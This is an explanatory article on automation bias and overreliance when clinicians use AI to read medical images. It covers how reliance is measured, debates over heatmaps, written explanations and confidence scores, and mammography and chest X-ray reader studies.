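# Overreliance on AI answers about images: explanations, confidence displays and errors that look right

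## What it means to accept an answer about an image without checking it

AI systems read medical scans, match faces and describe photographs, and people often act on the results without checking whether the image supports them. Overreliance means following a model's wrong answer when the user could have done better without the model. Research on overreliance draws on aviation psychology, medical imaging and the study of how people use computers.

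Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen (2025), in *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation in lung cancer*, published a set of X-rays on which commercial software had circled suspected lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers. A consultant radiologist who reviewed the false alarms found that two of the circles enclosed the shadow of a nipple. Others marked a shoulder blade or a blood vessel running straight along the X-ray beam. The software had processed old films, so nobody acted on those circles. But suppose someone reading X-rays in ordinary work sees one of the nipple films, already circled and labelled "nodule". They glance at the circle, see a round grey spot inside it, and ask for a CT scan that the patient does not need. They have confirmed that the spot is there without asking whether it could be a nipple, which they could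 often have settled by looking at the same place on the other side of the chest.

The same software also circled a spot low in the right lung of a 62-year-old man with a history of smoking, whose original report had recorded no abnormality. Three years and ten months later, a CT scan showed a mass there, by then a stage IV cancer. A reader who dismissed the circle as a false alarm would have shown underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a model's answer when it is right and the user's own answer is wrong. Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues chose their cases knowing which patients went on to develop cancer, but a reader at the time has only the film and the circle. A general warning to trust the software less would help that reader reject the circle around the nipple, but would also make them more likely to miss this man's cancer.

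### The tendency and the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over finding and weighing the evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation research. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots flying scenarios in highly automated cockpits, and used the term for the errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of actively searching for information. In *Automation*, Skitka reported that students with an imperfect monitoring aid made more correct responses on a simulated flight task than students without one, but missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce.

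It is better to distinguish automation bias from overreliance. Automation bias is a person's tendency and operates on every film, including those where the machine is right, whereas overreliance happens only on a film where the machine is wrong. A radiologist who examines only the areas the machine has circled has a strong automation bias even in a week when every circle is correct. Some papers treat the two terms as synonyms. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automation, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives much the same definition for a policy audience.

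The resulting errors are of two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine output, such as ordering a scan because the software circled a nipple. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Omission errors are harder to guard against, because the reader has no mark to disagree with. A reader could have made both errors on one film in a British study, *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, where the software marked the patient's first rib as abnormal and left a cancer in the lower left lung unmarked. Across the study, the software raised false alarms on 16.8% of the films without cancer and missed 36.9% of the cancers.

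Not every false alarm is dangerous. On another film in the British study, the software marked a pacemaker, which a trained reader is very unlikely to mistake for a tumour. Marking a nipple shadow, however, is a plausible error, meaning a wrong answer that a person looking at the image could easily take to be right.

Anchoring is a subtler effect, in which a figure or answer someone has already seen pulls their judgement toward it, even if they don't adopt it outright. For example, pathologists estimate by eye what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. One who would have said 20% might see a model's figure of 50% and settle on 35%. A count of accepted answers would miss this effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) treat anchoring as a form of automation bias when people fail to move far enough away from a faulty figure.

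### What a check consists of

To check an answer about an image, the user first finds the part of the image that the answer depends on and asks what else could look like that. The user then examines the rest of the image, because the model may have missed something there. Much of the evidence is outside the image. Radiologists normally weigh the patient's history, symptoms, laboratory results and earlier images, as Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues point out. They may also need a second film, with a small marker on each nipple, to check a spot that might be a nipple shadow. The user also has to be willing to accept whichever conclusion the evidence supports, rather than stare at a circled spot until it starts to look like a nodule.

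The order of these steps also matters. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) outlines good practice, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting the system, treat its output as one piece of evidence, and follow up any disagreement. In bad practice, the output anchors the clinician's judgement, and the clinician defers to the system when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale and does not claim that real clinicians fall into two groups.

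Checking answers helps only if people can detect the errors. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of a model's errors were random and undetectable, the best policy would be to accept every answer from a model that is better than you on average and ignore every answer from one that is worse. When software mistakenly circles nipples, a reader can learn to expect and catch the error. Some users cannot compare the answer with the picture. A blind person who asks a phone what a photograph shows has to check another way, perhaps by taking a second photograph or asking someone nearby.

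### What the user sees along with the answer

The simplest display is a bare label, such as "nodule" or a name under a face. For a mammogram, the label may be a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a mammogram is. Category 0 means more imaging is needed, 1 means there is nothing to report, 5 means the findings are highly suggestive of cancer, and 6 means a biopsy has already proved cancer.

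Many systems add a visual explanation, an image or overlay meant to show what in the picture led to the answer. A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the regions that most influenced the model's output. A box or circle marks the supposed finding. Comparison images are earlier cases, usually with a known diagnosis, that resemble the one on the screen. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate the hoped-for benefit with a child who has only seen big dogs and mistakes a very small one for a rat. If a model answers "dog" and highlights the part of the picture that led to its answer, it may help the child see that the animal has a dog's features on a smaller scale.

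Marking the image is less helpful on the film where the nipple shows up as a spot. A circle correctly shows where the spot is, and a heatmap highlighting the nipple could correctly show which part of the image led to the output, but neither is evidence that the spot is a nodule.

Written explanations give reasons in a sentence or paragraph that the model produces with its answer. They have become common with vision-language models, which take an image and text and reply in text, as chatbots that accept photographs do. A written explanation for the nipple film might mention a round, well-defined density in the lower part of the lung, which would also be an accurate description of a nipple's shadow.

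Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer, whether or not it convinces anyone. A persuasive explanation can have little to do with how the model arrived at an answer such as "nodule". An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right, or the reverse. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe an attempt to account for these mismatches when measuring reliance.

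The software in the review by Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues gave each abnormality a confidence score from 0% to 100% and flagged anything above 15%. The meaning of such a score depends on its calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. A higher score can go with a higher chance of disease even when the scores aren't calibrated, so a reader who takes "20%" to mean that one in five films with that score shows the abnormality may be badly wrong.

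### Why agreement is not overreliance

The fact that a reader accepted the model's answer proves little. The reader may have looked carefully and come to the same view, or may already have been wrong, so that the model only confirmed the mistake. To tell these cases apart, we need to know the reader's first answer, the model's answer and the reader's final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments, describe how competing schemes label these combinations. The table gives two of the schemes.

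| First answer | Model's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
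| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted |

The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who leave out the four combinations in which reader and model agreed from the start. If the reader's first answer, the model's answer and the reader's final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the reader relied on the model or on their own judgment. If the final answer differs from both earlier answers, the change doesn't count as reliance. They also see an ethical difference between a wrong model answer that leads a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis and one that matches a mistake the physician would have made anyway.

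This narrower count fits the definition of overreliance better, since a right first answer is direct evidence that the user could have done better alone. But it probably misses some harm. An unsure reader who writes down a wrong first answer might, without the model, have looked again or asked a colleague. If the model gives the same wrong answer and the reader stops checking, the case isn't counted.

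Figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable. Of the 22 experiments, ten used the traditional view, ten used the appropriateness view, and two used the dominance view. The dominance view uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where a reader who was wrong takes correct advice, which most other researchers consider the purpose of an AI aid.

Surveys of trust do not solve the problem, because they measure an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. A person can follow advice from a source they distrust because it still seems like the best option.

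### How researchers measure it

Much of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under controlled conditions. To record what people answer without the AI, experimenters usually have them answer alone, then show them the model's answer and let them revise. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this stepwise design. Rosbach and colleagues instead had pathologists do the whole task unaided, then repeat it with AI help after a two-week gap. If the AI's mark is on the screen from the start and there is no separate unaided reading, nobody knows what the reader would have said without it.

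The most direct measure of harm is the rate of negative consultations, which Rosbach and colleagues credit to Goddard and colleagues. A negative consultation is a correct first judgement that wrong advice overturns:

negative consultation rate = (right first answers overturned by wrong advice) / (all right first answers)

Schemmer and colleagues proposed separate rates for the two kinds of reliance error. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the reader was wrong at first and the model was right, and relative self-reliance covers cases where the reader was right at first and the model was wrong.

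relative AI reliance = (cases where the reader switched to the right answer) / (cases where the reader was first wrong and the model right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the reader kept the right answer) / (cases where the reader was first right and the model wrong)

AI reliance and self-reliance both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reader would score 1 on each. A reader who accepts every AI answer scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a reader who ignores the model scores the reverse.

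For estimates on a scale, such as a tumour-cell percentage, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

The pathologist who began at 20%, saw advice of 50% and ended at 35% has a weight of (35 − 20)/(50 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the estimate did not move, and 1 means the pathologist fully adopted the advice. Moving away from the advice gives a negative value, and going past it gives a value above 1. If the first estimate equals the advice, the measure is undefined because the denominator is zero.

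Some researchers clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can hide how strongly people reacted. Others divide the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the final estimate and the advice, which always gives a score between 0 and 1. However, this method can give the same score to someone who stopped short of the advice and someone who overshot it. With a first estimate of 20% and advice of 50%, final answers of 40% and 80% both score 0.67, even though 80% overshoots the advice by 30 points.

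A positive weight on advice does not by itself indicate bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that going about halfway toward well-meant, independent advice is generally rational, and that people on average go only about 30% of the way. Judging bias requires comparing how far people move toward bad advice with how far they move toward good advice.

### One hundred X-rays

In an invented set of 100 X-rays, the only question is whether a nodule is present. The model is wrong on 20 of them. The reader alone would be right on 15 of those 20, but switches to the model's wrong answer on 6 of those 15. The model is right on the other 80. The reader alone would be wrong on 25 of those 80, but switches to the model's correct answer on 15 of those 25. The reader never changes an answer that already matches the model's.

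| Reader alone | Model | X-rays | What the reader does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 55 | keeps the answer | 55 |
| wrong | right | 25 | adopts the model's answer on 15 | 15 |
| right | wrong | 15 | gives way on 6 | 9 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | keeps the answer | 0 |

Relative self-reliance is 9 out of 15, or 60%, and relative AI reliance is 15 out of 25, also 60%. The reader alone would have been right on 70 films. With the model's help, the reader corrected 15 wrong answers and abandoned 6 right ones, ending up right on 79. Overreliance can therefore coexist with a net benefit. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar balance among 46 physicians answering written dermatology questions. Assistance corrected 110 wrong first answers and overturned 23 right ones.

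The rate of overreliance in the invented set depends heavily on the denominator. The 6 spoiled answers are 6% of all the films, 8.6% of the 70 that the reader had right at first, and 40% of the 15 on which a right reader faced wrong advice. On the traditional view, the 5 shared mistakes also count, which makes 11 of the model's 20 errors, or 55%. A reported rate of overreliance therefore means very little without its definition and denominator. Agreement is even less informative, because the reader's final answer matches the model's on 81 films and only 6 of those are overreliance in the narrow sense.

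The model alone is right on 80 films, one more than the reader with its help, so the reader would have gained one film by accepting every answer. That comparison treats a missed cancer and a needless scan as equally bad. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate, in terms of performance, only if the person and the model together beat both the person alone and the model alone, and this reader narrowly fails that test. A reader who could always tell good advice from bad would have been right on 95 films. The 16-film difference comes from 6 cases of overreliance and 10 of underreliance.

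The net gain depends on the model as well as on the reader's habits. The number of right answers gained is relative AI reliance times the number of films where only the model is right, or 0.6 × 25 = 15. The number lost is the share of right answers given up times the number of films where only the reader is right, or 0.4 × 15 = 6. The net gain is therefore 9 answers. If the model were right on only 10 of the films that the reader gets wrong, instead of 25, a reader with the same habits would gain 6 answers and lose 6.

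## Four views of why wrong answers are accepted

In the invented set of 100 X-rays, the reader gave up a right answer on 6 of the 15 films where only the model was wrong. Researchers disagree about why people do this and what would stop them. Some blame a lack of information about how the model reached its answer, some blame the explanations meant to provide that information, and others blame the effort that checking takes. A fourth view is that these 6 films matter less than the 15 other films on which the model corrected the reader. Many researchers accept parts of more than one view.

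### Users lack the means to judge

One view is that people accept wrong answers because a bare answer gives them nothing to question. A radiologist who sees only the word "nodule" next to an X-ray, for example, doesn't know which part of the image the software reacted to. The proposed remedy is to show what the model relied on, which is the aim of explainable AI research. Heatmaps were meant to show whether a model was using the relevant part of an image. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the worry behind this research, that opaque reasoning can put clinicians off a tool but can also lead them to trust it too much.

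The view is most convincing when a model has learned a shortcut. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts among the features that can accompany a diagnosis in the training images but are unrelated to the disease. A heatmap that highlights a staple gives the clinician a reason to reject the answer, which the word "cancer" alone would not.

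Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explainable AI against seven criticisms. One is that users misread explanations. They reply that researchers misread p-values too, and that the answer is better training, not giving up significance tests. Another is that doctors already prescribe drugs that work for unknown reasons. Cinà and colleagues think an X-ray machine is a better comparison, because only specialists may operate one, and they must know something about how it works to control the ways it can fail. They also want clinical trials, but argue that trials alone cannot prevent a loss of control, because somebody has to notice unforeseen failures, and the doctor using the tool is well placed to do so.

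A diagnosis made by AI needs an explanation, but *Clinician's guide to trustworthy and responsible artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging* makes an exception for segmentation, in which software traces the outline of a structure such as a heart chamber, because a physician can see whether the outline fits.

Clinicians often ask for explanations. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists who used AI on chest X-rays every day, one of whom named heatmaps and confidence levels as the most useful information. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists used a simulated AI to help judge how far lung cancers had spread. They rated explanations as useful for confirming or challenging its answers, and said explanations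 made them more willing to adopt the AI. But someone can find an explanation useful and still accept a wrong answer because of it. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* offers more direct support. People without medical training interpreted radiology reports, and when both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved them toward the right answer.

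Those were written reports, and explanations are harder to judge for images, as Cinà and colleagues concede. If a model's prediction rests on a patient's weight and blood sugar, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense, but a single pixel means nothing by itself. When a heatmap covers a kidney, the doctor can't be sure that the model recognised a kidney and not something else in the same place.

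### Displays persuade whether or not the answer is right

A doctor who sees the highlighted kidney will probably assume that the model recognized a kidney. Critics of explainable AI think such assumptions do more harm than the missing information did. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns that a saliency map shows "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The risk is greatest when the highlighted area is where a clinician would expect it to be, as on the nipple film.

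Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to the way developers produce most explanations, which is to train a second, simpler algorithm to imitate the original model's outputs. The imitation is never perfect, so the reasons it gives may not be the real reasons for an output, and changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for almost the same image. Users get what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. They may also fit the explanation into a story they already believed. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, and less on whether anyone can explain it. They do not object to models simple enough for people to follow directly.

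In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reject the hope that current explanation methods will make decisions about individual patients transparent. In a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when they could not. She would reserve explanations for audits, in which specialists search a model for flaws and biases. She argues that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data came from a different population.

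In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired people with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve the pair's performance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be chance. The explanations increased agreement, with no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. Overall reliance still improved a little, as it will if explanations only make people agree more often and the model is usually right.

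Explanations do not always persuade people to accept advice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that people liked the explanations and spent time looking at them, but accepted no more of the advice than before. It concludes that they treated the explanations as reassurance and did not evaluate them as evidence. Because this reassurance did not change their decisions, the study only weakly supports the idea that displays cause overreliance.

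### Checking costs too much, or is impossible

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh, often without noticing, the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain. They deny that overreliance is an inevitable weakness of the human mind. For example, people rarely send their boss a suggested automatic reply when the email is important. On this account, many explanations fail to reduce overreliance because checking them is as much work as doing the task. If someone has to estimate the calories in a meal from a photograph, an AI's list of calories per ingredient gives them several estimates to check instead of one.

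Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on mazes and found that highlighted routes reduced overreliance in hard mazes but not in easy ones. They caution that a highlighted patch of an image is less informative than a complete route.

Fok and Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. For example, finding a way through a large maze may take an exhaustive search, but anyone can follow a line drawn from start to exit and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that a route works, but a line that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit.

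Whether an explanation lets a reader verify an answer depends on the question as well as the format. Fok and Weld compare two answers supported by highlighted text. The first is that Einstein was born in Ulm, which a highlighted sentence from a trusted source confirms. The second is that a film review is positive. The highlighted passages praise the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Even if the highlights accurately show what influenced the model, the reader still has to read the whole review to discover the mistake.

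Fok and Weld agree that a highlight outside the lung on a lung scan should raise concern, but they give two reasons why explanations rarely help this much. Models often make mistakes for believable reasons, as with the nipple shadow. A model can also be right even though its explanation is wrong, in which case the user either rejects a correct answer or has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld think that when someone is making a single decision, being able to verify the answer matters more than having a faithful explanation of how the software reached it. Defenders of explainable AI, by contrast, generally want explanations to be faithful. A note telling the reader to compare a spot on a chest image with the same place on the other side of the chest would be useful even if the software had never made that comparison.

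Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested notes of this kind in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. Their 56 clinically trained participants judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with AI advice that was wrong on six of them. Half the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and the signs to look for there. When the advice was wrong, this group looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer looking at the X-ray. This does not necessarily mean that they caught more errors.

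Fok and Weld also sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, including two image-classification studies that used heatmaps or similar displays. In the remaining three they did, but showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had also worked. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

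Verification also requires knowledge. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, asked 200 people to guess professions from short biographies. An AI suggested an answer, and half the participants also saw which words had influenced it. The highlights reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on easy biographies, but not on the hardest ones, where people working without AI had disagreed most. The benefit's decline with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI but not for accuracy. Ambiguous biographies may lack the clear solution that a patient person can find in even a hard maze. Zhang and colleagues draw the parallel with medical images, where some diagnoses are less clear than others.

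### When a check pays

The choice that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe can be reduced to four quantities. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the chance that a look would reveal the error, and c the cost of looking. Someone who accepts without looking expects to lose q × L. Someone who looks pays c, and their expected loss from errors falls to q × (1 − d) × L. Looking therefore pays when

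q × d × L > c

Suppose that 5% of the answers are wrong, checking the image reveals half of the errors, accepting a wrong answer causes a loss of 200, and checking takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5, so it is worth the effort. The break-even error rate is 4%, so a user who believes that only 2% of the answers are wrong expects a benefit of 2 and skips the check.

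| Situation | q | d | L | c | q × d × L | Does looking seem worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User knows the true error rate | 0.05 | 0.5 | 200 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| User thinks errors are rarer | 0.02 | 0.5 | 200 | 4 | 2 | no |
| Same user, but a look reveals every error | 0.02 | 1 | 200 | 4 | 4 | breaks even |
| Same user, but a look costs a quarter as much | 0.02 | 0.5 | 200 | 1 | 2 | yes |
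| Cheap look, but a display makes errors seem rarer still | 0.005 | 0.5 | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

Defenders of explainable AI expect an explanation to raise d and also to raise the user's estimate of q on a particular image, as when the heatmap highlights a staple. Critics who think displays persuade users expect the estimate of q to fall on every image, including those the model gets wrong. Researchers who emphasise effort want to reduce c. The table shows why, since this user would have no reason to look even if looking caught every error, but would have one if looking took less effort.

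An easy check is of little use if d is low. Glancing inside the circle on the nipple film takes little effort but reveals almost nothing. For a blind user, d is zero for any check that depends on seeing the picture, so only other kinds of check are useful.

### The danger is overstated

There are several arguments for worrying less about overreliance, though not all the researchers behind them share that conclusion. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that many studies report automation bias while others report little or none, even when the AI has a similar role. They attribute these differences to poorly described tasks, tests without a realistic context and too little testing with the people a system is meant for. These faults make any single rate of overreliance hard to trust, but they don't show that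 the true rate is low.

Experimenters also choose how many errors to plant. If readers accept 40% of a model's wrong answers, a model that errs on a quarter of the films adds wrong answers on up to 10% of films, while one that errs on 2% adds them on less than 1%. Participants may also have little reason to be careful. Zhang and colleagues paid a bonus of one penny per correct answer, and average earnings were about £8 an hour. The AI was wrong on 5 of the 19 biographies that counted in the assisted phase, so even a check that would catch any error was worth about one second of a participant's time. A radiologist has far more at stake but may see so few errors that checking starts to seem pointless, so laboratory results could either overstate or understate the problem.

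Supporters of this view can also point to overall results. Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, describe a randomised trial of breast screening in which AI-supported reading found 244 cancers, against 203 with standard reading, without increasing recalls. Conti and colleagues still regard automation bias as a serious risk and recommend explainable AI.

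Fok and Weld would judge whether someone relies too much on an AI by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by how each case turned out. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, the person should follow the AI, and that decision is still sensible on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, just as it can be sensible to see the best doctor in the world and still have a bad outcome. Fok and Weld acknowledge that someone who defers purely on the AI's track record can never outperform it.

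Checking can also do harm if it leads the user to reject a right answer, which the inequality assumes never happens. In the worked example, 95% of the answers are right. If checking led the user to reject just 1% of those, at the same loss of 200, it would add an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.01 × 200 = 1.9. The total loss from checking would then be 5.9, more than the benefit of 5, so the user would do better not to check. The case of the man whose early cancer the software circled is an example of the harm such a rejection can do.

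This is a good argument against telling people to check everything, but it does little to justify ignoring errors that an easy, well-targeted check would have prevented.

### Where the views make different predictions

Visual explanations provide the most direct test of these views. If people accept wrong answers because they lack the means to judge them, a heatmap should help them reject those answers, especially when the model has used a shortcut. If people accept them because displays are persuasive, displays should increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The verification theory predicts little benefit from most heatmaps and more from a display that lets users determine whether the answer is right, as a comparison image sometimes might. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these predictions, because persuasion also raises accuracy when the model is usually right.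 Experiments need to report separately how people responded to wrong answers.

The dispute over written reasons is about what makes them useful. Defenders of explainable AI want them to reflect what the model relied on. Fok and Weld argue that they must direct the reader to something they can check, which is of little help to a user who cannot see the image. If people treat reasons as proof, a fluent but false reason should persuade them as well as a true one.

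A confidence figure directly affects the user's estimate of q. Low figures could lead users to check more carefully the images where errors are most likely, and high figures could let them defer sensibly, which would fit the view that the danger is overstated. Both benefits depend on the figures being well calibrated and on users reading them correctly. Critics of confidence displays would expect a high figure to reassure people even when it is badly wrong.

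If looking at the image is the remedy, as some views hold, plausible errors should be hard to catch, because looking reveals little about them. Persuasive displays should make them even harder to catch. Someone who thinks the danger is overstated can reply that a nipple shadow on a chest X-ray might have fooled the reader without any software, in which case following the software's circle was not overreliance.

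Errors are usually rarer in practice than in the laboratory but do more harm, and people in a busy clinic have less time to check each answer. The cost-benefit account therefore predicts more checking in some settings and less in others. The view that the danger is overstated predicts that harm will shrink when professionals use a good tool on real patients. Earlier detection software for mammograms is a reason not to assume this. Pesapane recounts that American clinics adopted it widely, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit.

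## How often trained readers follow a wrong reading

In experiments, the rate at which radiologists and pathologists followed a wrong AI reading ranged from about 7% to more than 50%. Most of this variation comes from how the researchers designed the task and what they counted.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

Some of the highest rates come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In it, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system, though the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

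| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups did about equally well when the system's suggestions were right, so the less experienced readers did worse only when it was wrong. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

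The table's 82.3% and 45.5% come from different mammograms, and the radiologists saw a suggestion with every one, so nobody knows how they would have rated the same images alone. The gap therefore combines the help from right suggestions, the harm from wrong ones and any difference in difficulty between the images. If the very experienced readers would have rated 60% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 14.5 points, or by 34.5 points if they would have rated 80% correctly.

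Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reports that readers were more likely to choose a wrong category when the system had suggested that category. Inexperienced readers also followed suggestions that were too high the most. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

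Sánchez accepts the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not as an estimate of how large the effect is in routine screening. The system was wrong on 30% of the test mammograms, far more often than software in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. The effect may not be limited to advice from machines. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

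### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British national breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with commercial software. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The software marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100, and in this study it displayed only marks that scored at least 10. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked.

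On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader catches) was 71% without the software and 39% with it. A typical reader found 10 of the 14 alone but only 5 or 6 with the software. Experienced screeners made these omission errors on cancers they had mostly been able to see on their own.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, the readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with the software, against 0.47 without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues attributing the undetected lesions to reduced search effort. This may partly explain the misses, but the difference is about one fixation in a 30-second reading, which seems too small to account for four or five lost cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and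 dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

A smaller experiment with chest X-rays found a similar effect. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 films in four sessions at least a month apart. The radiologists read the films first alone and then with sham AI results that labelled each film "normal" or "abnormal". Four of the films showed a cancer that the sham AI called normal. The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers when reading alone and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the AI, depending on how the researchers presented the result. The analysis covers only five radiologists, so each percentage is based on 20 readings, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest runs from 21.5% to 46.9%. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who suspected that the experiment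 was about the readers and not the software.

Bernstein and colleagues also cite a study of older computer-aided detection software. Readers without the software correctly identified 46% of the cancers it missed, while a separate group using it identified 21%.

### Why wrong marks can go with better results

In the study by Taib and colleagues, the software wrongly marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women. Readers still cleared more of these women with the software than without it. Their median specificity, the share of healthy women a reader correctly clears, rose from 21% to 39%, or from about 3 of the 14 women to 5 or 6.

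*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes one of these cases. The software had placed three marks on a normal mammogram. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region as suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so with the software.

One reason is that the readers were extremely suspicious to begin with. Two-thirds of the 60 mammograms showed cancer, whereas screening finds it in well under 1% of women, and readers who sense that cancers are common will recall more women. When reading alone, these readers had wrongly recalled about 11 of the 14 healthy women, so they had a lot of room to improve.

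The marks also carried scores, and a low score can be reassuring. On the normal mammogram that AuntMinnie describes, the marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used software from the same company and counted a mammogram as flagged only if its highest score reached 40, a threshold that an earlier study had matched to the average radiologist in ordinary screening. By that standard, the software would not have flagged this mammogram. A reader worried about a marked spot might well dismiss it because it scored only 35, and a reader worried about some other spot might dismiss it because it had no mark.

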